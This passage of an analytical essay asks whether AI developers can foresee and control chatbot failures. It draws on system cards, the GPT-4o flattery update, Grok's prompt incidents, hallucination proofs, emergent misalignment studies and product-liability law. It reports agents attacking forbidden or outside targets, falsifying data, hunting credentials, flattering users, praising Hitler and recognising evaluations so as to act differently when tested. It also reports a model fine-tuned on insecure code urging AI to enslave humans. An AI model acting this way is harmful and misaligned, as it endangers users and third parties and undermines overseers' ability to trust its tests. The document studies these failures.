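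The October update also had small drawbacks. The model's hallucination rate on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52%, and it did very slightly worse on prompts about extremism. Anthropic reported a similar trade-off in June 2026. Its Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated and flattered users markedly less than the previous version, but its replies were slightly more often discouraging or moralising. These side effects are minor compared with the gains, and the companies found them by measuring.

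### Agents with and without instructions

For AI agents, the GPT-6 Astra system card separates the effect of written instructions from the effect of changing the model. OpenAI gave its models office tasks involving email, web browsing and sales software, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions that invited mistakes. Every task had a safe way to finish it. In half the comparison the agent also received a confirmation policy, which tells it when to stop and ask the user, for example before buying something. These are the shares of tasks with a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase or a leak of private data:

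| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The instructions alone more than halved Sol's failures and cut its unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Replacing Sol with Astra helped even more, but Astra is more capable in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Instructions made little difference to Astra, perhaps because it already behaved much as the policy required.

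The UK government's AI Security Institute found that instructions had a much larger effect on Astra in a different setting. It simulated hard cybersecurity tests in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed accessible. When the task description did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When a sentence or two ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took such actions in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

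After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI ran its own test of similar behaviour by planting a tempting but forbidden target inside some extremely hard hacking problems. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this does not prove Astra will stay within bounds elsewhere, and the institute's findings support that warning. In the institute's runs, Astra's reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be a simulation, so it may behave differently on a real network.

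### Flattery by accident

In April 2025 OpenAI unintentionally made ChatGPT much more flattering with an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI, the chatbot could also respond by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked useful on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone meaning to reward flattery. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, and a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66.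 If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, which it later called "the wrong call". Its release process had no specific test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery.

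OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday night, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. Restoring the earlier version of the model took about another day. OpenAI published no figures for how flattering the model was at any stage, so the size of the change is unknown. Its admissions are fairly credible because they are embarrassing, though it also benefits from presenting the episode as an honest mistake that it soon fixed.

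The episode gives some support to the claim that developers cannot control outputs, because competent engineers combined several changes that looked harmless and got a result they had not predicted. But they failed to predict a whole category of behaviour, which they already knew about and could have tested for. The result also came from training rather than randomness. Training had made flattering answers more likely, so the same sampling procedure produced more of them.

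### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced several failures of its chatbot Grok in 2025 to the system prompt. In February an instruction briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and the company blamed a former OpenAI employee, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. On 14 May Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. IT-Online quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

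Of these episodes, the May one comes closest to control over a single output. Whoever changed the prompt chose Grok's message, though not its exact words. This does not show that xAI could have ruled out a particular bad reply, because it is easier to make a model give a chosen message than to guarantee that it will never give a particular bad one.

The worst episode began on the night of 7 July, when, by xAI's account, an update accidentally restored old instructions. Over the next 16 hours Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which put part of the blame on users. Two days later xAI blamed its own instructions in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

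xAI's engineers had found the cause through ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes. They identified three passages, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and another that told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. The company said these instructions led Grok to continue the tone of a thread even when the thread contained hate speech. So users did steer the model, but the instructions had made it far easier to steer.

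xAI did not publish how often Grok failed with and without each passage, so outsiders can't check its diagnosis. It also had a reason to call the change an accident. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that xAI had told Grok by 6 July to give "politically incorrect" answers, and brought back a prompt that allowed them on 15 July. On that account, xAI had wanted something like the offending instruction, even if it had not wanted praise for Hitler.

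The *New York Times* test that the article describes is better evidence of what instructions can do, because xAI had no part in it. Reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, and put them to Grok with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported at the time, in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, that one change was an instruction to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. A business version without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

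But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The instructions clearly changed what Grok tended to say, but imprecisely. A developer could fairly cite this in court to argue that it can strongly influence a model and still not get the result it wants.

AI Forensics, an outside research group, collected 20,000 images that Grok made on X between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Around half showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. By 13 and 14 January the share had fallen below 10%, according to the group's report *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The group inferred that xAI had added some safeguards, though some users may also have stopped asking for such images once the practice became notorious. Grok's own website and app could still generate far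 more explicit images than Grok on X, which suggests that the safeguards around the model mattered a great deal and that xAI had not applied the same ones everywhere.

### Measuring a rate before release

OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, but developers now have better ways to discover such a change before customers do. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method called deployment simulation, in which the company takes past conversations, has a new model write the next reply in each, and counts how often the replies go wrong. The company can use that count as a forecast and check its accuracy after release by measuring real conversations in the same way.

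*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's account of the research, reports a check of this kind on GPT-5.4. When the real rate of a type of bad behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. However, predicting whether a failure will become more or less common is easier than predicting how common it will be.

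The company used the method on Astra before releasing it. It replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used an automated monitor to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without the user's approval. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts (about one in 740) and 34 of Astra's (about one in 1,600), a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol did. The results depend on the monitor's accuracy, and OpenAI's engineers may not use agents the way its customers do.

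A company that has measured one serious failure in 1,600 tasks and then sells millions of tasks cannot easily call the next such failure unexpected, even though it can predict only how often failures will happen, not which tasks will fail.

Developers can also use measurements to catch accidents in time to act on them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that two new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these and some child safety problems by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chatbot site. This is a quick remedy, but other businesses can use Anthropic's models without that prompt. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai than in software that used it without a system prompt. A deployer that leaves out such instructions may therefore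 get a higher failure rate than the developer's own customers.

Tests are less informative when a model can recognise them. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in about half of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of how well Astra was aligned. Replaying real conversations reduces this problem. Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of OpenAI's replayed tasks, and when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model did so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

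Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because they don't have access to users' conversations with chatbots. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit of how chatbots respond to delusional users, states that little is known about how chatbots behave across hundreds of millions of users beyond a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledges that, because conversations are private, the most informative evidence about how models behave is often available only to the companies that built them.

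## What training has not removed

Even the largest improvements from training have left some failures, and developers have a serious technical case that they cannot control some of these. Very little of that case depends on randomness. Computer scientists have proved that certain language models must make errors. Training a model on one narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks, in ways that surprise the people who trained it. A failure can also be too rare for an affordable test to find, yet common enough to harm someone every day.

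### A truth designed to contradict the model

The broadest proof is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that always finishes and gives one output for each input. It treats the truth as another such function, which gives the correct output for each input. Under the paper's definition, a model hallucinates if it still gives a wrong output for at least one input, however many examples it has trained on.

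The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Here is a small version with three models and three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | no | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Truth | no | yes | yes |

The bottom row reverses Model 1's answer to question 1, Model 2's answer to question 2 and Model 3's answer to question 3, so every model is wrong at least once. The full proof has infinitely many rows and columns, with a separate row for each model at each stage of its training. A small change to the bottom row makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

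The proof is valid, but the "truth" in it is a function that the authors constructed to contradict the models. It shows that every model gets some imaginable world wrong, but not how often a model will be wrong about Mark Walters. The same proof applies to any computer program that answers questions, including a bank's accounting software, and no court would excuse a bank on that ground. The proof also doesn't depend on randomness, because each model in the table always gives the same answer to a given question.

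Xu and colleagues also list real problems that are too hard for current models, such as writing out every string of a given length in a two-letter alphabet, which at length 50 means more than a quadrillion strings. But a model can decline such a task, and the question of whether a radio host embezzled money is not that kind of problem.

The proof has two acknowledged limits that matter for liability. A model that never answers can't hallucinate, so the proof applies only when a model answers a question outside its training data. The main theorem also doesn't apply to a model that gets extra information about the truth from a database or search engine, as many chatbots now do. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) draws a more hopeful conclusion in its title, and most courts would accept an error rate that is negligible but above zero.

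### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a result that is closer to real life because it gives a rate of hallucination for calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text well.

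Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. They assume that the training text is entirely true, that the world doesn't change, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. Their model generates text without a prompt.

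The proof starts from a statistical estimate by I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If 20% of the facts in a large sample appear there only once, then about 20% of the facts in new text will be missing from the sample. About 20% of a calibrated model's factual statements must therefore be ones that weren't in its training sample. The model can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and most of the possibilities are false, so nearly all of these statements will be false.

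In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues extended this to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know". They compared writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose someone uses the model to sort statements into valid and invalid, by accepting those to which it gives a high enough probability. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The sorting test is half valid statements and half random errors, so each possible error makes up 1/(2E) of it. The model accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, so the share of its output taken up by each false statement it accepts is at least twice that statement's share of the test. Rejected true statements also lead to errors, because a calibrated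 model has to put some probability on unlikely statements, and too few of those are true.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them about people whose birthday appears only once. With 100 million examples, an s of 20% and perfect calibration, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

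This is good evidence for developers in one respect. Private people's details appear in training text once or not at all, so we should expect that a model fresh from pretraining would invent details about the life of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. More training text wouldn't necessarily prevent this, even if all of it were true.

But Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models that have only had pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is very badly calibrated. Post-training can also escape the bound by giving up calibration. Kalai and Vempala also warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. They saw no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about facts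 that appear repeatedly in the training text, or to get arithmetic wrong.

The rate in the original theorem also isn't quite the one a court would care about. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is a statement that the source of the training text could contain. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks.

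### The price of a blank

When a model declines to answer, it also withholds some answers that would have been right, and it withholds more of them as the developer gets closer to zero errors. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 67 right and 33 wrong. It is confident about 60 of them and gets 57 right. It guesses at the other 40 and gets 10 right.

If the developer trains the model to leave questions blank instead of guessing, it gives 57 right answers and three wrong ones. Users lose one right answer for every three errors avoided, which is worthwhile for anyone asking about crimes or medicines. But the model can't distinguish its last three errors from its 57 right answers. The only way to remove them is to answer nothing, which would lose 19 right answers for each error avoided. A developer can fairly say that nobody should expect it to go that far.

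Real models show a similar trade-off. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models released in 2025. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it left the question blank. The paper gives the share of right answers and a score that subtracts the wrong ones, and the error rates follow from these:

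| Model | Right, one answer | Wrong, one answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models and a third from Claude. It also removed some right answers from every model, but far fewer than wrong ones. The method is crude, and it needs extra computing but no retraining. Kalai and colleagues say other methods are more effective or more efficient. A developer whose model invents an accusation would therefore have to explain why it used none of these methods, at least for questions about real people.

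### Bad code and praise for Nazis

Developers have a stronger defence when training itself has unexpected effects. In February 2025 researchers reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told people that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in reply to innocent questions. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1,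 the figure was about 50%.

The researchers then changed the training data to find out what caused the misalignment. Secure code did not cause it, and neither did the same insecure code when the user had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The flaws alone were apparently not enough, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the model learned from the apparent intent behind them. But they also produced misalignment by training on lists of numbers such as 666 and 911, which another model had written after being told to be evil.

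No ordinary developer trains a product to sabotage its users' code. Other researchers found that at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure to cause broad misalignment, so a few bad examples in a large set probably wouldn't cause it. A more realistic danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by cheating. Several groups have found that reward hacking can also cause broad misalignment, and a developer can reward cheating without meaning to.

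Researchers still disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues strengthened individual features of this kind in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found stories about villains and domination. Another account, summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), is that behaving badly in general is a simpler solution for a model to learn than behaving badly on one task.

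Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the layer of each model that predicted best. They also found that rewriting the same training material in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

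This research changes what a developer can call unforeseeable. A developer whose model went wrong in this way in early 2025 would have had a good defence, because the effect surprised specialists. By June 2026, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues could also predict alignment scores from a model's activity before fine-tuning (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026). Even without a prediction, a developer can run the eight questions in a few minutes after fine-tuning.

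Repairing the model may be harder than it first seemed. Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the misalignment, but the quick recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate can hide different problems. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice give harmful recommendations. A developer that tests for only one of these problems could miss the other.

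### Ten thousand clean tests

Testing can't prove that a failure will never happen. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1 in 3,333. A model that fails once in 5,000 answers would still pass all 10,000 tests about 13.5% of the time, and at a million answers a day it would fail about 200 times a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer needs three million tests without a failure, and has to grade them all. If an automated grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, people will have 3,000 false alarms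 to check.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that models with similar scores on ordinary benchmarks can differ by a factor of ten or more in how often they are expected to fail in real use. These forecasts assume that a model's answers are independent of one another. They also depend on what counts as a failure, since counting only harmful answers gives a lower rate than also counting gibberish.

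The tests must also resemble what users will do. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes a model fail half the time and the rest never do, for an overall failure rate of 1 in 2,000. If a developer tries 100 prompts 100 times each, it runs 10,000 tests but has a 90% chance of missing every dangerous prompt. If it tries 10,000 different prompts once each, its chance of seeing no failure is less than 1%.

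*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had another model reword each harmful request 25 times. Small differences in wording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The risk on one request was a poor guide to the model's behaviour, but estimates over many requests accurately predicted the risk on new ones.

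Forecasts can still miss the worst cases. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), researchers used test results to forecast how likely eleven models were to begin a reply with an offensive word on the worst of a larger set of toxic prompts. The forecast was too low for all eleven, which can happen when the test set lacks some rare kind of input. But the researchers also found that fine-tuning could make models' worst failures easier to forecast, so how predictable a model is depends partly on its developer.

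Replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does before a release, has a similar limitation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* acknowledges that the method can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. If a new model can spend money and the old one couldn't, the old conversations contain few situations in which it could waste money. Public conversations also become outdated quickly. WildChat, a collection that outside auditors can use, comes from ChatGPT users in 2023 and 2024.

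### The thousandth message

Many safety tests consist of a single question and answer, but some lawsuits involve people who talked to chatbots for weeks or months. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which the user keeps pursuing the same harmful goal over a long conversation. Models from several developers became less safe as the conversation went on, including ones that did well on the first message. The experiments don't isolate the cause, and the results depend partly on the automated judge that scored the responses.

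Users can change a model's behaviour without bad intentions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes 100 conversations on each of several subjects, each up to 15 turns long, in which an AI played the user. Researchers measured how far the model's internal activity moved from its usual pattern as a helpful assistant. It moved little in conversations about coding and writing, but a long way when the simulated user discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or asked about the model's own awareness. Such a shift is not itself a harmful reply, but it happened in the kind of conversation where a bad reply is most dangerous.

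Models can drift during coding too. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports tests of 23 models from 10 organisations on transcripts of long programming sessions. Some drifted substantially, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves, and summarising the conversation to shorten it did not reliably reset them. The transcripts came from other models' sessions, so the results may not show how each model drifts in its own.

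One possible explanation is that the developer's instructions carry less weight as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds. A developer can't test every possible conversation of 1,000 messages, but it can simulate a few thousand long ones. It can also repeat its instructions, suggest a break or start a new session. The countermeasure in *ContextEcho* moved all 23 models back towards their normal manner.

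### What would happen with sampling switched off

Whether switching off sampling would prevent an error depends on how the model divides its probability between the possible answers. In these invented cases, the model always gives its most probable answer when sampling is off:

| The model's probabilities | Wrong with sampling | Wrong without sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer 90%, wrong answer 10% | 10% | 0% |
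| Right answer 40%, wrong answer 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 365 birthdays, almost equally likely | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Only the errors in the first row come from sampling. The model gives the right answer a higher probability but occasionally draws the wrong one. A developer can remove most of these errors by lowering the temperature or comparing several answers. Some very rare harmful replies to ordinary prompts are probably sampling errors too, and a developer who attributes those to chance is at least describing them accurately.

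In the second row, the wrong answer is the most likely one, so switching off sampling makes the model wrong every time. The self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues counted are similar, but the wrong answer is usually even more likely.

The third row shows a systematic tendency to guess, which is easy to mistake for bad luck because the guesses vary at random. The model gives a different birthday each time someone asks. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation, meaning an arbitrary answer given when the model lacks the information. Without sampling, the model would still guess, giving each person one fixed birthday and being right for only about one person in 365. This is the easiest kind of error to catch, because the answers disagree.

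The experiment with two answers gives rough proportions. The check missed about a third of the errors by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok and two-thirds of Claude's, probably because the model had given much the same wrong answer twice. The errors it caught were a mixture of unlucky draws and guesses, which the published figures don't separate.

Emergent misalignment is systematic, since Li and colleagues still got harmful answers with sampling switched off throughout their main experiment. Drift in long conversations is probably systematic too, because earlier messages change the probabilities of everything that follows. However, one unlucky reply early on might also send a conversation in a bad direction.

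ChatGPT's accusation against Walters looks like a guess. Chance probably explains why it named him, but not why it was so likely to describe a document it couldn't open.

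## Whether the law excuses a failure that is predictable only as a rate

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and people have 10 million conversations with it a day. Its developer should expect about 100 dangerous conversations a day. If they are independent, the number will fall between about 80 and 120 on 95% of days, and the chance of a day with none is about 1 in 10⁴³. Yet the developer can't say who will get dangerous advice next, and someone who has one conversation a day has only a 0.4% chance of getting any in a year.

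The developer may not know the rate at first. It would need to run about 300,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. But within a week of release, about 700 dangerous conversations will have taken place, and a company that reads complaints and checks samples of conversations should find some of them. A developer's claim that the failure surprised it is therefore more believable on the first day than three months later.

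### The event or the kind of harm

California's cases on exploding bottles suggest that a company can owe a duty of care without being able to foresee the particular accident. In *Saporito v. Purex*, a case about bottles of household bleach, the California Supreme Court held that the maker had to use methods "reasonably designed to prevent dangerously defective bottles" from reaching the market. That duty covers how the company makes all its bottles, and it applies even if nobody could have picked out the one that would explode. The UK taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question" also suggests that the particular act need not be foreseeable.

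Knowing the failure rate helps a jury decide whether a developer should have taken a precaution, although it doesn't make the developer negligent, as the judge in *Walters* held. Suppose a safety check costs a tenth of a cent per conversation and would stop every dangerous one. The check looks pointless for any single conversation because it almost never changes anything. Over a day of 10 million conversations, it costs $10,000 and prevents 100 dangerous ones, or $100 for each.

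It is harder to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm. A description as broad as "harm from something a chatbot wrote" makes every harm foreseeable, while one as narrow as "a false claim that Mark Walters embezzled money" makes none foreseeable. A sensible description identifies a failure that a developer could have tested for, such as "inventing the contents of a document that the model couldn't open". Developers would still have an excuse for some failures that surprised them, such as emergent misalignment before researchers had reported it.

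### The exploding bottle

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a restaurant refrigerator when the fourth one exploded in her hand. Someone at the restaurant threw away the pieces. She won in the California Supreme Court (*Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, 1944) even though she couldn't identify anything the bottling company had done wrong and the company showed that it regulated the pressure and inspected the glass by eye.

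An engineer from the bottle manufacturer testified that it tested about one bottle in 600, at 450 pounds of pressure per square inch for a minute. A filled bottle normally has less than 50. The engineer called the tests "pretty near" infallible. But the bottling company also refilled old bottles, and it didn't repeat the tests on those. The majority said that if such tests weren't commercially practicable, the company should not reuse the bottles.

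That answer is harsh on a developer who says that testing for rare failures costs too much. The majority could give it because the industry had a nearly infallible test, and developers have no comparable test for language models.

Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought a manufacturer should be liable even without negligence if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspection, and a defect injures someone. He reasoned that a manufacturer can guard against recurring hazards and insure against the losses, while an injury may ruin the victim. Traynor accepted that such injuries might be intermittent and haphazard, but called the danger "a constant risk and a general one". That description also fits an AI model that fails 100 times a day. The American Law Institute adopted a similar rule of strict liability in 1965.

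The comparison with a chatbot fails because the defects are of different kinds. If the glass had a flaw, Escola's bottle differed from sound ones before she picked it up, and a better inspection might have found it. Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot gets the same model, so there is no defective copy to find. Traynor was also writing about products that people use without inspecting them, whereas chatbot developers tell users to check the answers. That warning matters less when the user is a child or in a crisis, or when the person harmed never saw the answer.

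### A flaw in one unit or a risk in all of them

*Generic Product Risks* (Page, 1983) distinguishes flaws in a few units, such as a foreign substance in a jar of mayonnaise, from generic risks, which endanger everyone who uses the product but harm only some of them. One of its examples is DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters.

A chatbot's failures mostly fit the generic category, because the same model produced both the dangerous answer and 99,999 acceptable ones, and the sampling program usually worked as its engineers designed it to.

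This classification makes the plaintiff's task harder, but it doesn't excuse the developer. Page notes that manufacturers can reduce some generic risks by changing the design, while others, such as the sharpness of a knife, are essential to what the product does. A developer can often make a chatbot's dangerous answers, which users don't want, rarer without reducing the variety they do want. This weakens any defence that treats the danger as part of a chatbot's variety, as a developer might by comparing that variety to a knife's sharpness.

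A plaintiff could reply that each answer is a separate unit, and that the developer's published rules for the model are its specification. Every answer that broke the rules would then be a manufacturing defect, and the developer would be liable however careful it had been. Courts will probably resist this argument. Judge Conway let Garcia sue over the design of Character.AI but not over the ideas in its conversations, and after that ruling it would be odd to call each reply a product.

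Some AI failures, such as a damaged copy of the model or a server running the wrong version, do look like manufacturing defects. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 may be another example. By xAI's account, an update had accidentally restored old instructions, so users got a product that xAI had not intended. If a court treated Grok as a product and believed that account, xAI could not defend itself by proving that it had been careful.

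### Drugs with unavoidable side effects

Developers' best precedent is comment k, a note the American Law Institute attached to its 1965 rule. The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* reprints it. The comment makes an exception for products that are "quite incapable of being made safe" in the present state of human knowledge. Its main example is the early rabies vaccine, which often had serious side effects but prevented a dreadful death. A seller who prepares such a product properly and gives proper warnings is not strictly liable for the harm it causes, provided the risk is reasonable.

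American law sometimes excuses a failure that is predictable only as a rate. Comment k, for example, can excuse a drug company that knows one patient in 100,000 will react badly but doesn't know which one.

The conditions are difficult for developers to meet, though. A product qualifies only if nobody knows how to make it safe, and OpenAI more than halved one agent's harmful outcomes just by giving it written instructions. Failures that remain after a developer has used every available method fit the conditions better. The benefit also has to justify the risk, which is plausible for a medical chatbot used by someone who can't see a doctor, but less so for one that plays a character from *Game of Thrones*. And a drug's warning reaches the patient or the prescribing doctor, whereas a chatbot's warning doesn't help someone like Suzanne Adams, whose son was the user.

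Lawyers disagree about how much comment k protects. Bexis (2011), on a blog about drug and medical device law, argues that an unavoidably unsafe product can't have a design defect at all, so plaintiffs can sue only over its preparation or its warnings. If a court applied this view to a chatbot, a plaintiff couldn't argue that its developer should have trained it differently.

A product must first qualify as unavoidably unsafe. In *White v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1988), the Ohio Supreme Court's majority held that even prescription drugs and vaccines do not qualify automatically, and that courts must decide case by case. The majority found that the whooping cough vaccine in that case did qualify, and Justice Douglas dissented on that point. A chatbot company is unlikely to face an easier test than a vaccine maker.

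Page would narrow the exception. He argues that courts applying comment k have in effect gone back to negligence, and that manufacturers should be strictly liable at least for generic risks that were unknown when they sold the product. That change would make little difference to false accusations, which developers have known about for years, but much more to an unexpected failure such as emergent misalignment, where a developer's defence against a negligence claim is strongest.

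### Animals with known tendencies

Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner of a domestic animal is liable even without negligence if the owner knew that the animal had an unusually dangerous tendency and that tendency caused the injury. An owner who knows that a dog bites strangers is liable even if nobody could have predicted when it would bite. Because the rule depends on knowledge of a tendency, it shows more plainly than the bottle cases that a defendant need only foresee the kind of harm. A company that receives a complaint like Starbuck's similarly learns what its product tends to do.

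The word "unusually" helps developers, because the traditional rule doesn't make every owner strictly liable for a first bite by an ordinary dog, even though all dogs can bite. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts was ordinary for a chatbot, as its expert in *Walters* more or less did. The stronger argument is that developers, unlike dog owners, created the models whose tendencies they are describing. An industry could also make a dangerous tendency "ordinary" by leaving it in all its products.

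### Accidents that imply negligence

Escola won her case through the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". It lets a jury infer negligence from the accident alone if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and the accident is of a kind that doesn't ordinarily happen without the defendant's negligence.

The bottle exploded in the restaurant, but the court accepted that the company had controlled it when any negligence would have occurred. Escola still had to show that she had handled it carefully and that nothing had damaged it since delivery. The California Supreme Court later refused to apply res ipsa loquitur where a plaintiff hadn't shown that the item was unchanged since it left the defendants.

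A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers has more control than the bottling company had, because it still operates the model at the moment of failure. The user's prompts correspond to the waitress's handling of the bottle, so a plaintiff would have to show that the prompts were ordinary. If someone has downloaded an open model and retrained it, the developer can reasonably say that the model has changed since release.

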